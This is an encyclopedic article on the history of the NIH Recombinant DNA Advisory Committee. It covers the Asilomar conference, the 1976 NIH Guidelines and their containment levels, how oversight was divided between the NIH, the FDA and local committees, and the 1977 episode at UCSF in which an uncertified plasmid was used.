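# The NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee and public oversight of genetic engineering

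## The technology, the committee and the other bodies that reviewed it

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on genetic engineering from 1974 to 2019. The NIH is the US government's main funder of biomedical research and is not a regulator. Biologists had asked for such a committee because they had learned to move genes between unrelated species and could not tell whether the results would be dangerous. The RAC drafted the NIH Guidelines, the rules for this research, which the NIH first issued in June 1976. From the 1980s it also examined plans for research that put genetic material into people, called human gene transfer or, more commonly, gene therapy. It did this work in open meetings, and some of its members were not scientists. In April 2019 the NIH stopped sending it individual trials, widened its remit and renamed it the Novel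 and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC). NExTRAC met for the last time in September 2025.

### A frog gene in a bacterium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, usually so that a cell will copy or use the result. The historian Yi (2025) reconstructs one of the earliest cases, from 1973, in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. John Morrow, a graduate student at Stanford University, had a very pure sample of DNA from the frog *Xenopus*. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, had a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries and copies separately from its chromosome. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, had EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs.

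EcoRI leaves a "sticky" end at each cut, and any two such ends will pair up, whatever species the DNA came from. The three researchers could therefore cut open the plasmid and cut the frog DNA with the same enzyme, then mix the two. Some of the rings closed again with a stretch of frog DNA inside, and a second enzyme, ligase, sealed the joins. The researchers then put the rings into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Cohen's plasmid carried a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, which served as a marker because only bacteria that had taken up a plasmid would grow in the presence of the drug. Each of these bacteria divided repeatedly, copying the frog DNA along with its own, and produced a colony of identical cells, called a clone. The bacteria also transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, the first step by which a cell uses a gene.

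Morrow had picked frog ribosomal DNA partly because it seemed unlikely to worry anyone. Every organism has ribosomal genes, which help build the cell's machinery for making proteins. But the procedure did not require frog DNA. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, concluded that any kind of gene from any organism could probably be inserted into *E. coli*. This generality made the method both medically promising and alarming. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Recombinant DNA Technology* lists insulin and human growth hormone among the treatments that resulted from it.

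### What biologists feared

*E. coli* was convenient to work with, but it raised safety concerns because strains of it live in the human intestine, where they exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues warned in a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that new DNA placed in *E. coli* might spread among people, animals, plants and other bacteria with unpredictable effects, possibly including a new infection. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist in whose laboratory Morrow worked, chaired the group, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences.

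Concern about cancer predated the frog experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, another of Berg's students, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to copy genes from SV40, a tumor virus, in *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, objected that a gut bacterium with cancer-causing genes might spread through the human population, and he contacted Berg to have the work stopped. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the project that winter. By June 1972 Mertz had found a much easier way to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid. She sterilized the resulting molecules in an autoclave and never put them into bacteria. Yi points out two risks in this experiment, that bacteria might gain the virus's genes and that the virus might gain bacterial genes.

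Berg later had his laboratory's staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed to the virus, although no one reported an illness. The test was for an ordinary virus, not a recombinant one, and it could not show where the exposure had happened. Still, the results gave little reason to trust the laboratory habits of the time, which included sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth.

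Antibiotic resistance was a more familiar problem. Plasmids often carry resistance genes, which is why Cohen was studying them, and a new plasmid might carry resistance to a useful drug into a species that lacked it. Genes for bacterial toxins might spread the same way. Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance or toxin genes, or that would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA able to copy itself. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Two years later the NIH still called the hazards speculative, and admitted that its confidence in its own safety rules came from scientists' judgment rather than adequate data.

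### The founding in October 1974

Berg and colleagues had also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee on these hazards. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), a standard source that the NIH requested, wrongly credits "then–NIH Director" Donald Fredrickson with establishing the RAC in 1974. The NIH list of past directors has Robert Stone in the post from May 29, 1973 to January 31, 1975, and Fredrickson only from July 1, 1975. Fredrickson spent the year before his appointment as president of the Institute of Medicine, according to the NIH's biographical page, *Donald S. Fredrickson, M.D.*

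The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department included the NIH, formally established the committee on October 7, 1974. Ronald Lamont-Havers, signing for the NIH (1974) as acting director, told Berg this in a letter dated December 19. NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* gives the same date but names the NIH as founder, which is reasonable shorthand because the NIH received the request and ran the committee.

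Lamont-Havers conceded that the pace had been slow. The NIH had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 and the department's own procedures. He wrote that it could have moved like Britain's Medical Research Council only by acting alone, without the usual attempt to reach a consensus with scientists outside government. The new committee, originally called the Recombinant DNA Molecule Program Advisory Committee, first met in February 1975, right after the Asilomar conference, where scientists debated how such research could safely continue.

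### Who advised and who decided

Federal advisory committees let Congress, presidents and agencies draw on expertise from outside the federal government, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). Unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, the U.S. Code limits these committees to giving advice, and the president or a federal officer makes every decision on that advice. For the RAC, that officer was the NIH director. The 2005 version of NIH's *Charter Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* defines the committee's purpose as providing "advice and recommendations" to the director.

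The RAC debated three drafts of the 1976 Guidelines and sent its recommendations to Fredrickson, by then NIH director. He put the result before another panel, the Advisory Committee to the NIH Director, which for the occasion included consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. He then issued the Guidelines with the Secretary's agreement, as NIH (1976) announced on June 23. The Congressional Research Service (1982) describes the procedure that the revised Guidelines of 1978 set for later changes. The NIH had to publish a proposed change at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The RAC discussed the proposal and any public comments in open session, and the director then reviewed its recommendation and made the final decision.

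The same division applied to human gene transfer. The Institute of Medicine notes that, technically, the NIH director approved protocols (the written plans of clinical trials) on the basis of the RAC's decisions, though histories commonly say that the RAC "approved" them. When people say the RAC lost its power to approve experiments in 1997, they mean that the NIH stopped approving protocols. The RAC continued to review them but no longer recommended whether the NIH should approve them.

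### The NIH, the FDA and the local committees

In the 1990s and 2000s, a researcher who wanted to try gene transfer in a patient had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two committees at their own institution, as well as the NIH. The FDA regulates drugs and other medical products, and has treated gene therapies as under its authority since 1984. At the institution, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) assessed the danger to staff and neighbors, and an institutional review board (IRB) worked to protect the study's participants.

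| Body | What it is | What it examines | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, with the RAC advising until 2019 | Federal funder of research | Safety and, in RAC reviews, wider scientific and ethical issues | Sets the NIH Guidelines; approved gene transfer protocols until 1997; can withdraw funding |
| FDA | Federal regulator | Safety and effectiveness of the product | Whether tests in people may begin; whether the product may go on sale |
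| IBC | Committee at a research institution | Risk to staff, the public and the environment | Whether an experiment may go ahead there, and under what containment |
| IRB | Committee for an institution's human studies | Risk to participants and their informed consent | Whether a study may enroll people there |

The NIH's power comes from its funding, unlike the FDA's, which comes from law. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that the Guidelines lack the force of a regulation, but an institution that takes federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, including projects that the government does not fund. The Guidelines also require the institution to have an IBC. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* states that NIH policy requires an IBC to have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local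 community.

These reviews overlapped. A trial with investigators at several institutions could go before several IBCs and several IRBs, on top of the RAC and the FDA. In the Institute of Medicine's assessment, the RAC added a public venue, because the other bodies examined protocols in private.

The RAC no longer has a role in this process, but the other bodies do. *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* reports that since 2019 gene therapy trials have not had to be registered with the NIH or considered for RAC review, though IBCs still review them. According to Finch and Gostin (2026) in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, the FDA now authorizes testing in humans, and then an IRB and an IBC review the protocol at the institutional level.

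The local committees may soon work under different rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), open until October 19, 2026, contains a draft biosafety policy that would replace the NIH Guidelines. A comparison by NIH (2026) lists the main changes for IBCs. At present, an IBC must approve every experiment that transfers recombinant DNA into a person. Under the draft, it would have to approve clinical research only if the work involved certain biohazards, including products that can replicate, shed from the body or integrate into a patient's DNA. Its remit would expand to include naturally occurring disease agents and toxins but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. A single member could approve some lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, which the current Guidelines do not permit.

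### Timeline

The dates up to 2004 come mainly from the Institute of Medicine's chronology, but the 1983 steps come from *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. Most of the later dates come from Finch and Gostin. The Federal Register notices, NIH (1996) and NIH (2018), are the sources for the proposals made in those years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 7, 1974 | The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare establishes the committee. |
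| February 1975 | The committee first meets, just after the Asilomar conference. |
| June 23, 1976 | The NIH director issues the NIH Guidelines. |
| December 22, 1978 | Revised Guidelines take effect. |
| December 29, 1978 | The RAC gains 14 new members, including six non-biologists. |
| 1980 | A US investigator conducts the first human gene transfer experiments, in Italy and Israel. |
| 1982 | A presidential commission publishes *Splicing Life*, on genetic engineering in humans. |
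| April 11, 1983 | The RAC agrees to help the NIH respond to *Splicing Life*. |
| 1984 | The FDA determines that it will regulate gene therapy products. |
| 1985 | A RAC working group issues its first guidance on gene therapy protocols. |
| 1988 | The RAC backs its first clinical protocol, a gene-marking study. |
| 1990 | Researchers begin the first approved gene transfer study in a child with an immune disorder. |
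| 1995 | The NIH and the FDA agree that the FDA will lead the review of protocols. |
| July 8, 1996 | The NIH proposes to abolish the RAC. |
| November 22, 1996 | The NIH proposes instead to cut the RAC from 25 members to 15. |
| 1997 | The NIH stops approving protocols, and the RAC's review becomes advisory. |
| 1999 | Jesse Gelsinger dies in a gene transfer trial. |
| 2000 | The NIH moves RAC review ahead of IBC and IRB review. |
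| 2004 | The NIH opens a public database of gene transfer trials. |
| 2014 | The Institute of Medicine recommends RAC review for novel protocols only. |
| 2016 | The NIH restricts RAC review to protocols that meet set criteria. |
| August 17, 2018 | The NIH proposes to refocus the Guidelines on biosafety. |
| April 2019 | The NIH ends RAC review of protocols, and the RAC becomes NExTRAC. |
| May 2025 | NExTRAC's members learn that their committee will close. |
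| September 29, 2025 | NExTRAC holds its last meeting. |
| August 19, 2026 | The NIH publishes a draft policy to replace the NIH Guidelines. |

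## From the Asilomar conference to the 1976 rules

The biologists who asked for the RAC were practicing self-governance, in which members of a profession set limits on their own work before a government does. They also chose which problem the limits would address. Between 1973 and 1976 they focused mainly on keeping dangerous recombinant organisms inside laboratories, and the NIH wrote its first rules on that basis. People still disagree about whether that was the right problem and whether biologists should have been the ones to choose it.

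### The letter of July 1974

Berg's decision not to put genes from the tumor virus SV40 into *E. coli* applied only to his own laboratory. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, describes what happened next. At the 1973 Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, Boyer described methods that made recombinant DNA far easier to produce and allowed researchers to combine DNA from any two organisms. His listeners were excited, then worried, and they voted to write to the president of the National Academy of Sciences to ask for a group to examine the risks. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote the letter and made it public. The Academy responded by forming the committee that Berg chaired.

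By then Berg had a new reason for concern, because some of the scientists requesting plasmids wanted them for the same kind of tumor-virus experiment he had abandoned. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he gathered a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 to write the letter. It appeared on July 26 with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

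Berg and colleagues asked scientists to voluntarily defer only certain work with resistance genes, toxin genes and animal viruses, although some later accounts give the impression that they sought a halt to all recombinant DNA research. Researchers could still combine resistance genes in a plasmid if the same combination already existed in nature. They could also join ordinary animal DNA to a plasmid, as in the frog experiment, but Berg and colleagues urged them to weigh such plans carefully because the DNA of many animal cells shares sequences with tumor viruses.

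Berg and colleagues wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee that would oversee experiments to measure the hazards, develop ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975. In all of these requests, they treated accidental spread as the problem to solve. In the letter, they did not ask anyone to consider whether the research was desirable or what people might deliberately do with it.

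The signatories accepted that scientists would have to postpone some worthwhile experiments and might have to abandon others. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, and calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science. Restraint was easier to coordinate than it would be now. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) points out that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do this kind of work in 1975.

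### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California. Berg organized it with fellow biologists Singer, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* explained that the organizers had limited attendance so that people could discuss the risks frankly. They invited researchers who were using recombinant DNA or thinking of doing so, experts who could help assess the hazards, and people the session chairmen picked. They did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific agencies.

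By one count, the Asilomar conference had 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The NIH later gave slightly different figures, including 16 journalists and four attorneys. By either count, most of the nonscientists were journalists. The organizers recorded the proceedings on seven reels of tape but promised participants that the recordings would be used only as an archive, and they asked the Academy to forbid copying.

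Four of the five subjects on the program were scientific, and the fifth was "ethical and legal concerns". Alex Capron, one of the lawyers, recalled in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that scientists lined up at a payphone during breaks to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard of. The lawyers warned them that if they did not take the lead in being careful, "there would be others who would step in", with less knowledge of the field and less sympathy for it. Grace lists the risk of legal liability, separately from the risk of legislation, among the factors that seem to have mattered. The scientists therefore had self-interested reasons to agree on precautions, as well as concerns about safety.

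The organizers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the final session, participants debated it section by section, proposed changes and voted by a show of hands. They disagreed about the size of the risks, but nearly all accepted that most of the research could go ahead with adequate containment. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind, voted against the statement, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

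Afterward the organizers redrafted the text to reflect the votes and some later written comments. They dropped one section that participants had not discussed and that applied mainly to American institutions. They also outlined how someone might monitor compliance with the precautions participants had agreed on, though the conference had not settled who would do this.

### Matching precautions to estimated risk

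*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the central principle that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It sorts experiments into four classes by risk. Minimal-risk work called for only the rules of a clinical laboratory, such as wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench. Low-risk work added a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for procedures that might throw droplets into the air. Moderate-risk work called for gloves, lower air pressure than in the surrounding rooms, and weakened organisms. For high-risk work, researchers would work behind air locks, shower on leaving, and use organisms that rigorous tests had shown could grow only in the laboratory.

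The conference's most original contribution was the use of weakened organisms. Participants realized that they could breed bacteria, and the plasmids or viruses that carried genes into them, to be almost incapable of multiplying outside the laboratory. If an accident breached the physical barriers, the escaped bacteria would probably die. Some participants held unscheduled workshops at Asilomar to design these organisms.

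Nobody could measure the risks that the precautions were meant to match. Berg and colleagues conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They proposed starting with strict standards and revising them as evidence came in. They also wanted to defer some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

### What the organizers left out

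The organizers explicitly excluded two subjects, military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025), people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention of the early 1970s had largely dealt with weapons. That confidence now looks misplaced, since it later emerged that some states had defied the treaty.

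The NIH took a similar position on genetically altering people. When Fredrickson issued the Guidelines in June 1976, he stressed that the research did not aim to change human genes, though he acknowledged that some of its techniques might be relevant if anyone tried. The draft environmental impact statement had headings for long-range implications and deliberate misuse, but it came out in August, after the Guidelines had taken effect.

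### The criticism

Admirers of the Asilomar conference often recommend it as a model for other technologies, and AI researchers met at the same site in 2017 to draw up principles for their field. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, agrees that the conference's main legacy is its approach to self-regulation rather than any specific rule, but he considers that legacy a bad one. He and other critics object that scientists turned a public question into one of laboratory safety. Their objection can be set out in five steps, some better supported than others.

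1. Recombinant DNA raised questions about purpose as well as safety. This is hard to dispute. Grace notes that people at the time worried about eugenics, reproductive freedom and new weapons.

2. The people who chose which question to discuss had a stake in the answer. Most of the scientists at Asilomar wanted to use the technique, and Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on it in 1974. A stake is not proof of bad faith, however, and these researchers had put off experiments of their own.

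3. They chose a question that they could treat as a matter for experts. Once the issue was containment, a philosopher or a member of the public had little to contribute. The published statement has no section on ethics or law, despite the session on both, and comes closest in the duty it places on researchers to warn their staff of hazards. Even on containment the participants were not obviously the right experts. Grace observes that judging the risks took knowledge of infectious disease that most of them probably lacked.

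4. By answering the narrow question, they kept others from deciding the wider ones. The lawyers' warning gives this some support. But Fredrickson did put the draft Guidelines before a public meeting in February 1976, and some of those who commented urged him to turn them into binding regulations. The critics can reply that the public was by then commenting on rules whose subject scientists had already fixed.

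5. The public went along without being persuaded. In Hurlbut's view, self-regulation may win acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but in the end it has produced distrust. This is a claim about public opinion over five decades, and the events of the 1970s cannot establish it.

### The defense, and the meeting of 2025

In 1995, Berg and Singer drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They argued that scientists had avoided restrictive legislation by being open about the risks and reaching a consensus on how to work safely, and that recombinant DNA research and public discussion of genetics had then flourished. They counted as a success roughly what the critics object to, and the two sides disagree mainly about whether legislators would have served the public better.

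Defenders can also point to urgency, since other laboratories were already planning the tumor-virus experiments in 1974, while nobody could yet engineer a human being. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told Michigan Public that it was appropriate at the time to put the experts in a room, because so few people did this research. He has since come to think that researchers should not be the only ones with a say. Some of the benefits did not depend on whether recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg and the geneticist George Church both named better physical safety precautions as one of the conference's most important results, which is plausible given that everyone in Berg's laboratory had been exposed to SV40.

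These were good reasons to deal with containment first, but weaker reasons to let the same small group decide that everything else could wait.

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, and his fellow organizers had such criticisms in mind when they planned an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. In his opening address, Campos said the 1975 conference had been described as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, and an elitist attempt to escape regulation. He did not ask participants to choose among these competing accounts. The organizers widened both the guest list and the agenda. More than 300 people came, including regulators, social scientists, artists and a group of 60 younger participants. They discussed biological weapons, AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms.

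The organizers also gave up the idea of a single statement. Participants spent the next three months drafting and endorsing separate recommendations, which they called entreaties. Rice University published 27, including one that condemns biological weapons. Each needed the support of at least 10 percent of attendees. In 1975, a less varied group had answered a narrower question, and the NIH adopted its answer as interim rules almost immediately. The 2025 meeting largely addressed the complaints about who took part and what they could discuss, but the participants did not find a way for so varied a group to reach a decision. "Some were frustrated we didn't get further," said Joff Silberg, a Rice bioscientist who attended.

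### Writing the Guidelines

After the 1975 conference, the RAC had to turn general principles into rules for particular experiments. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes how the committee drafted them. David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the 1974 letter, led the first drafting group, and the full committee revised its text at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975. Many people wrote in to criticize the result, and most of them found it too lax. A second group, led by Elizabeth Kutter, rewrote it. In December the members compared all three versions line by line and voted on each item.

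Because the committee had so little data on the hazards, it relied partly on votes in place of evidence. In April 1976, for example, it voted 8 to 4 to allow weaker containment for DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates. The majority believed that the danger came from hidden viruses and that embryos were less likely to carry them. The minority doubted that viruses were the main problem in these animals and saw no reason to treat embryos differently.

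The final rules were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as the NIH said when it announced them. They also went beyond safety by requiring that experiments promise knowledge or benefits that conventional methods could not readily provide.

### Physical and biological containment

At Asilomar, each risk class had its own combination of laboratory barriers and weakened organisms. The Guidelines put these on two separate scales, so that researchers could trade one kind of protection against the other. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes both scales. The P levels describe the laboratory. The EK levels, named after *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, describe the "host-vector system", meaning the bacterium and the plasmid or virus that carries new DNA into it.

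| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practices of a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Added procedures and equipment to limit accidental escape, such as safety cabinets |
| P3 | Stricter measures, including lower air pressure than in the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility that lets out no contaminated air or untreated waste |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12 with a plasmid or virus that has little ability to spread |
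| EK2 | A weakened system in which, by laboratory tests, no more than one in 100 million copies of a marker gene survives outside special laboratory conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other relevant environments |

K-12 rarely settles in the human gut, but it can survive the trip through and might transfer a plasmid to the bacteria that live there. The Guidelines therefore called for plasmids that cannot transfer themselves. Such a plasmid can still move if its host picks up a second plasmid that can transfer itself, but this is rare. EK2 systems reduced the chance further through mutations that, for example, made the bacterium dependent on nutrients found only in a laboratory or caused it to die on contact with bile.

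The required combination depended mainly on where the new DNA came from. The table gives the basic levels for experiments in *E. coli*. All rows but the last cover "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert a mixture of fragments from an organism's DNA without knowing what each one does.

| Source of the DNA | Containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
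| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA required high containment because its genes might work in people and it might contain viruses able to infect them. Containment levels rose for some sources that produced toxins or carried disease, and fell for DNA that researchers had purified and shown to be harmless. The NIH relaxed many of these requirements in later revisions.

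### The forbidden experiments

The Guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment for the time being, even in a P4 laboratory, because the consequences would be so serious if containment failed:

- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, such as smallpox or Lassa virus, or from tumor viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as a moderate risk;
- deliberately copying genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
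- making plant diseases more severe or able to attack more species;
- releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA into the environment;
- giving microbes a drug resistance that they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a drug less useful in medicine or farming;
- growing more than 10 liters of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC granted an exception.

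Britain's guidelines of the same year did not ban any experiment outright. Compared with the 1974 letter, the American list kept most of the restrictions on toxins and drug resistance but allowed experiments with many animal viruses, including the experiment that had started the argument.

### Classifying SV40 in *E. coli*

Suppose a researcher in January 1977 wanted to insert the complete DNA of SV40 into a plasmid and grow it in a small culture of *E. coli* K-12, roughly as Mertz had planned in 1971. The researcher could determine in six steps how the published rules applied.

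1. Do the Guidelines cover the experiment? They apply to molecules that researchers make by joining DNA segments outside a cell and that can replicate in a host. This one qualifies.

2. Is it forbidden? SV40 causes tumors in newborn laboratory animals, but the National Cancer Institute rated it as a low-risk tumor virus, and the ban began at moderate risk. The experiment involves no potent toxin, no release and no large culture. As long as the plasmid carries only resistance genes that *E. coli* already acquires in nature, the researcher may proceed.

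3. Which set of rules applies? The host is *E. coli* K-12 and the new DNA comes from an animal virus, so the researcher turns to the entry for animal viruses. Separate rules covered the use of SV40 to carry other genes into animal cells.

4. What containment does that entry require? It calls for P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, whether the researcher uses all of the virus's DNA or only part. The reason is that both the plasmid and the virus have their own means of replication, so the combined molecule might act as a "double vector".

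5. Which option is available? Singer reports that nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, which leaves P4 with EK2. The NIH had certified a weakened strain called χ1776 for use with Cohen's plasmid, pSC101, so a suitable system existed. But few institutions had a P4 laboratory.

6. Can the researcher move to an easier level later? Yes, to P3 with EK2, if tests show that a particular clone contains no harmful part of the virus. The Guidelines counted one portion of such viruses, the "late region", as harmless. A clone with only that portion could move, while a clone with the whole virus would have to stay in the P4 laboratory.

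Morrow's frog DNA would have faced far lighter requirements. A mixture of frog fragments needed P2 and EK2, and a single fragment that was at least 99 percent pure and free of harmful genes needed only P2 and EK1.

The RAC would not normally have classified either experiment. The researcher made the first assessment, and a local biohazards committee certified that the laboratory and its staff were adequate. The panel of scientists that reviewed the grant application for the NIH then independently judged the hazard and the safeguards. The case would go to the RAC or to the NIH office that handled recombinant DNA only if these parties could not settle a disagreement.

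## Who was bound: grant conditions and voluntary compliance by companies

In 1977 a university biologist and a company biologist planning the same experiment had quite different obligations under the NIH Guidelines. Congress never passed a statute on recombinant DNA research, which courts could have enforced against everyone it covered. The NIH instead controlled universities by making compliance a condition of their grants. This condition bound only those who took the money, and the NIH could enforce it by withholding further funding. The NIH asked companies to comply voluntarily, and no one could enforce their promises to do so, though they may have had good reasons to keep them. A few states and cities passed laws of their own.

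| Source of the obligation | Whom it reached | What a breach risked |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of NIH funding | Every institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Suspension or loss of grants, or new conditions on them |
| State law or local ordinance | Laboratories in that place, in some cases including companies | Action by the state or city |
| Voluntary undertaking | Companies that chose to take part | No penalty from the NIH |

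### What the NIH could withhold

By 1980 the Guidelines applied to all recombinant DNA research at a university that took NIH money for any of it. If one scientist broke the rules, the NIH could suspend, end or attach conditions to the funding of that project, or of every project at the institution, according to *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, published in 1981 by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. A biologist funded by a private donation could put a colleague's federal grant at risk, so the university had a reason to supervise both.

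The NIH left most of the supervision to the university, which had to appoint a biological safety officer if it did P3 or P4 work. The university and its scientists had to report significant problems and violations, but the Guidelines did not define "significant". For the 15 to 20 percent of experiments that seemed riskiest, the institution filed a memorandum certifying that the work complied. The NIH abolished these memoranda in November 1980 and then depended almost entirely on institutions to report themselves.

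Other federal agencies that paid for recombinant DNA research, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, adopted the Guidelines as a matter of policy but kept some independence. In 1976 the Department of Defense reserved the right to depart from the rules for reasons of national security, a claim it had dropped by 1980. The National Science Foundation once funded an experiment with a species of yeast that the NIH had not certified. It argued that an ambiguous sentence in the Guidelines allowed it to certify the yeast itself, and the NIH then rewrote the sentence. The NIH had some leverage even over research that other agencies funded, because much of it took place at universities that also held NIH grants.

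### Why the NIH preferred guidelines to regulations

Some officials in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare wanted to issue the Guidelines as formal regulations, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014). They lost the argument, so the NIH could amend the Guidelines more quickly. Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the NIH amended them about every three months once the amendment procedure of December 1978 was in place. In June 1981 the NIH director gave the final decision on amendments to the head of one of the NIH's institutes.

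The revision of December 1978 had taken much longer. The RAC began drafting it in the spring of 1977, and the NIH published one proposal that September and another, 136 pages long, the following July. It mailed the second to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and took part in a departmental hearing before issuing the final text. Regulators expected to need at least as long. In September 1980 the head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, estimated that her agency would take about two years just to decide its policy on recombinant DNA in industry.

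Regulators also needed more evidence than the NIH did. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1980 that a workplace safety standard must address a significant risk, and nobody had shown that most recombinant organisms posed one. The NIH could require precautions against a hypothetical danger because it was setting conditions on its own grants.

A statute would have been harder to revise than the NIH's rules. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper by the physician and policy scholar Robert Cook-Deegan for a presidential commission on bioethics, compares the RAC's policy with German law. The RAC had said that it would not "at present" consider proposals to make inheritable changes to human genes, and it could start considering them simply by announcing a new policy. Germany had made such changes a crime, so its parliament would have to amend the law to allow them. People who wanted a firm prohibition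 could reasonably prefer the German approach, because the ease with which the NIH could correct its rules also made them easy to relax.

### The uncertified plasmid at San Francisco

In early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was racing at least two others to clone the gene for insulin. Two researchers in Boyer's laboratory there had designed a new plasmid, pBR322, which made cloning much easier. They also expected it to be less likely to spread between bacteria. The RAC provisionally approved it in mid-January but asked for more data. Under the Guidelines, nobody could use a new plasmid of this kind until the NIH director certified it, which he had not yet done.

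News of the RAC's decision reached UCSF by telephone and spread from one laboratory to another. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, apparently thought the RAC's approval meant he could use the plasmid pBR322. He used it to clone the rat insulin gene, and his colleague Peter Seeburg used it for rat growth hormone. Cook-Deegan calls the breach inadvertent at first, which seems right, since two people made the same mistake. But according to his chronology, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on February 4 that the plasmid was uncertified, and he confirmed on March 2 that he had the insulin gene.

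On March 19 Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. After the NIH certified an older plasmid, pMB9, in April, he used it to clone the gene again. His laboratory directors announced the achievement at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt. By then, tests had shown that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest systems available, so Ullrich had followed the rules by switching to a less effective and less safe plasmid. The NIH certified pBR322 on July 7.

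The public found out on September 30, when Nicholas Wade reported the story in *Science*. The Senate held hearings in November. The university and the NIH both investigated, and neither took further action.

Those investigations may have been incomplete. The University of California later sued Eli Lilly, an Indiana drug company, over the university's patent on the insulin gene, and the lawsuit brought out documents and testimony that the investigators had not seen. The trial judge questioned the investigators' findings and some of what the Senate had heard. The main dispute was over what the scientists did and later said after learning that they had broken the rules. An appeal was still pending when Cook-Deegan wrote.

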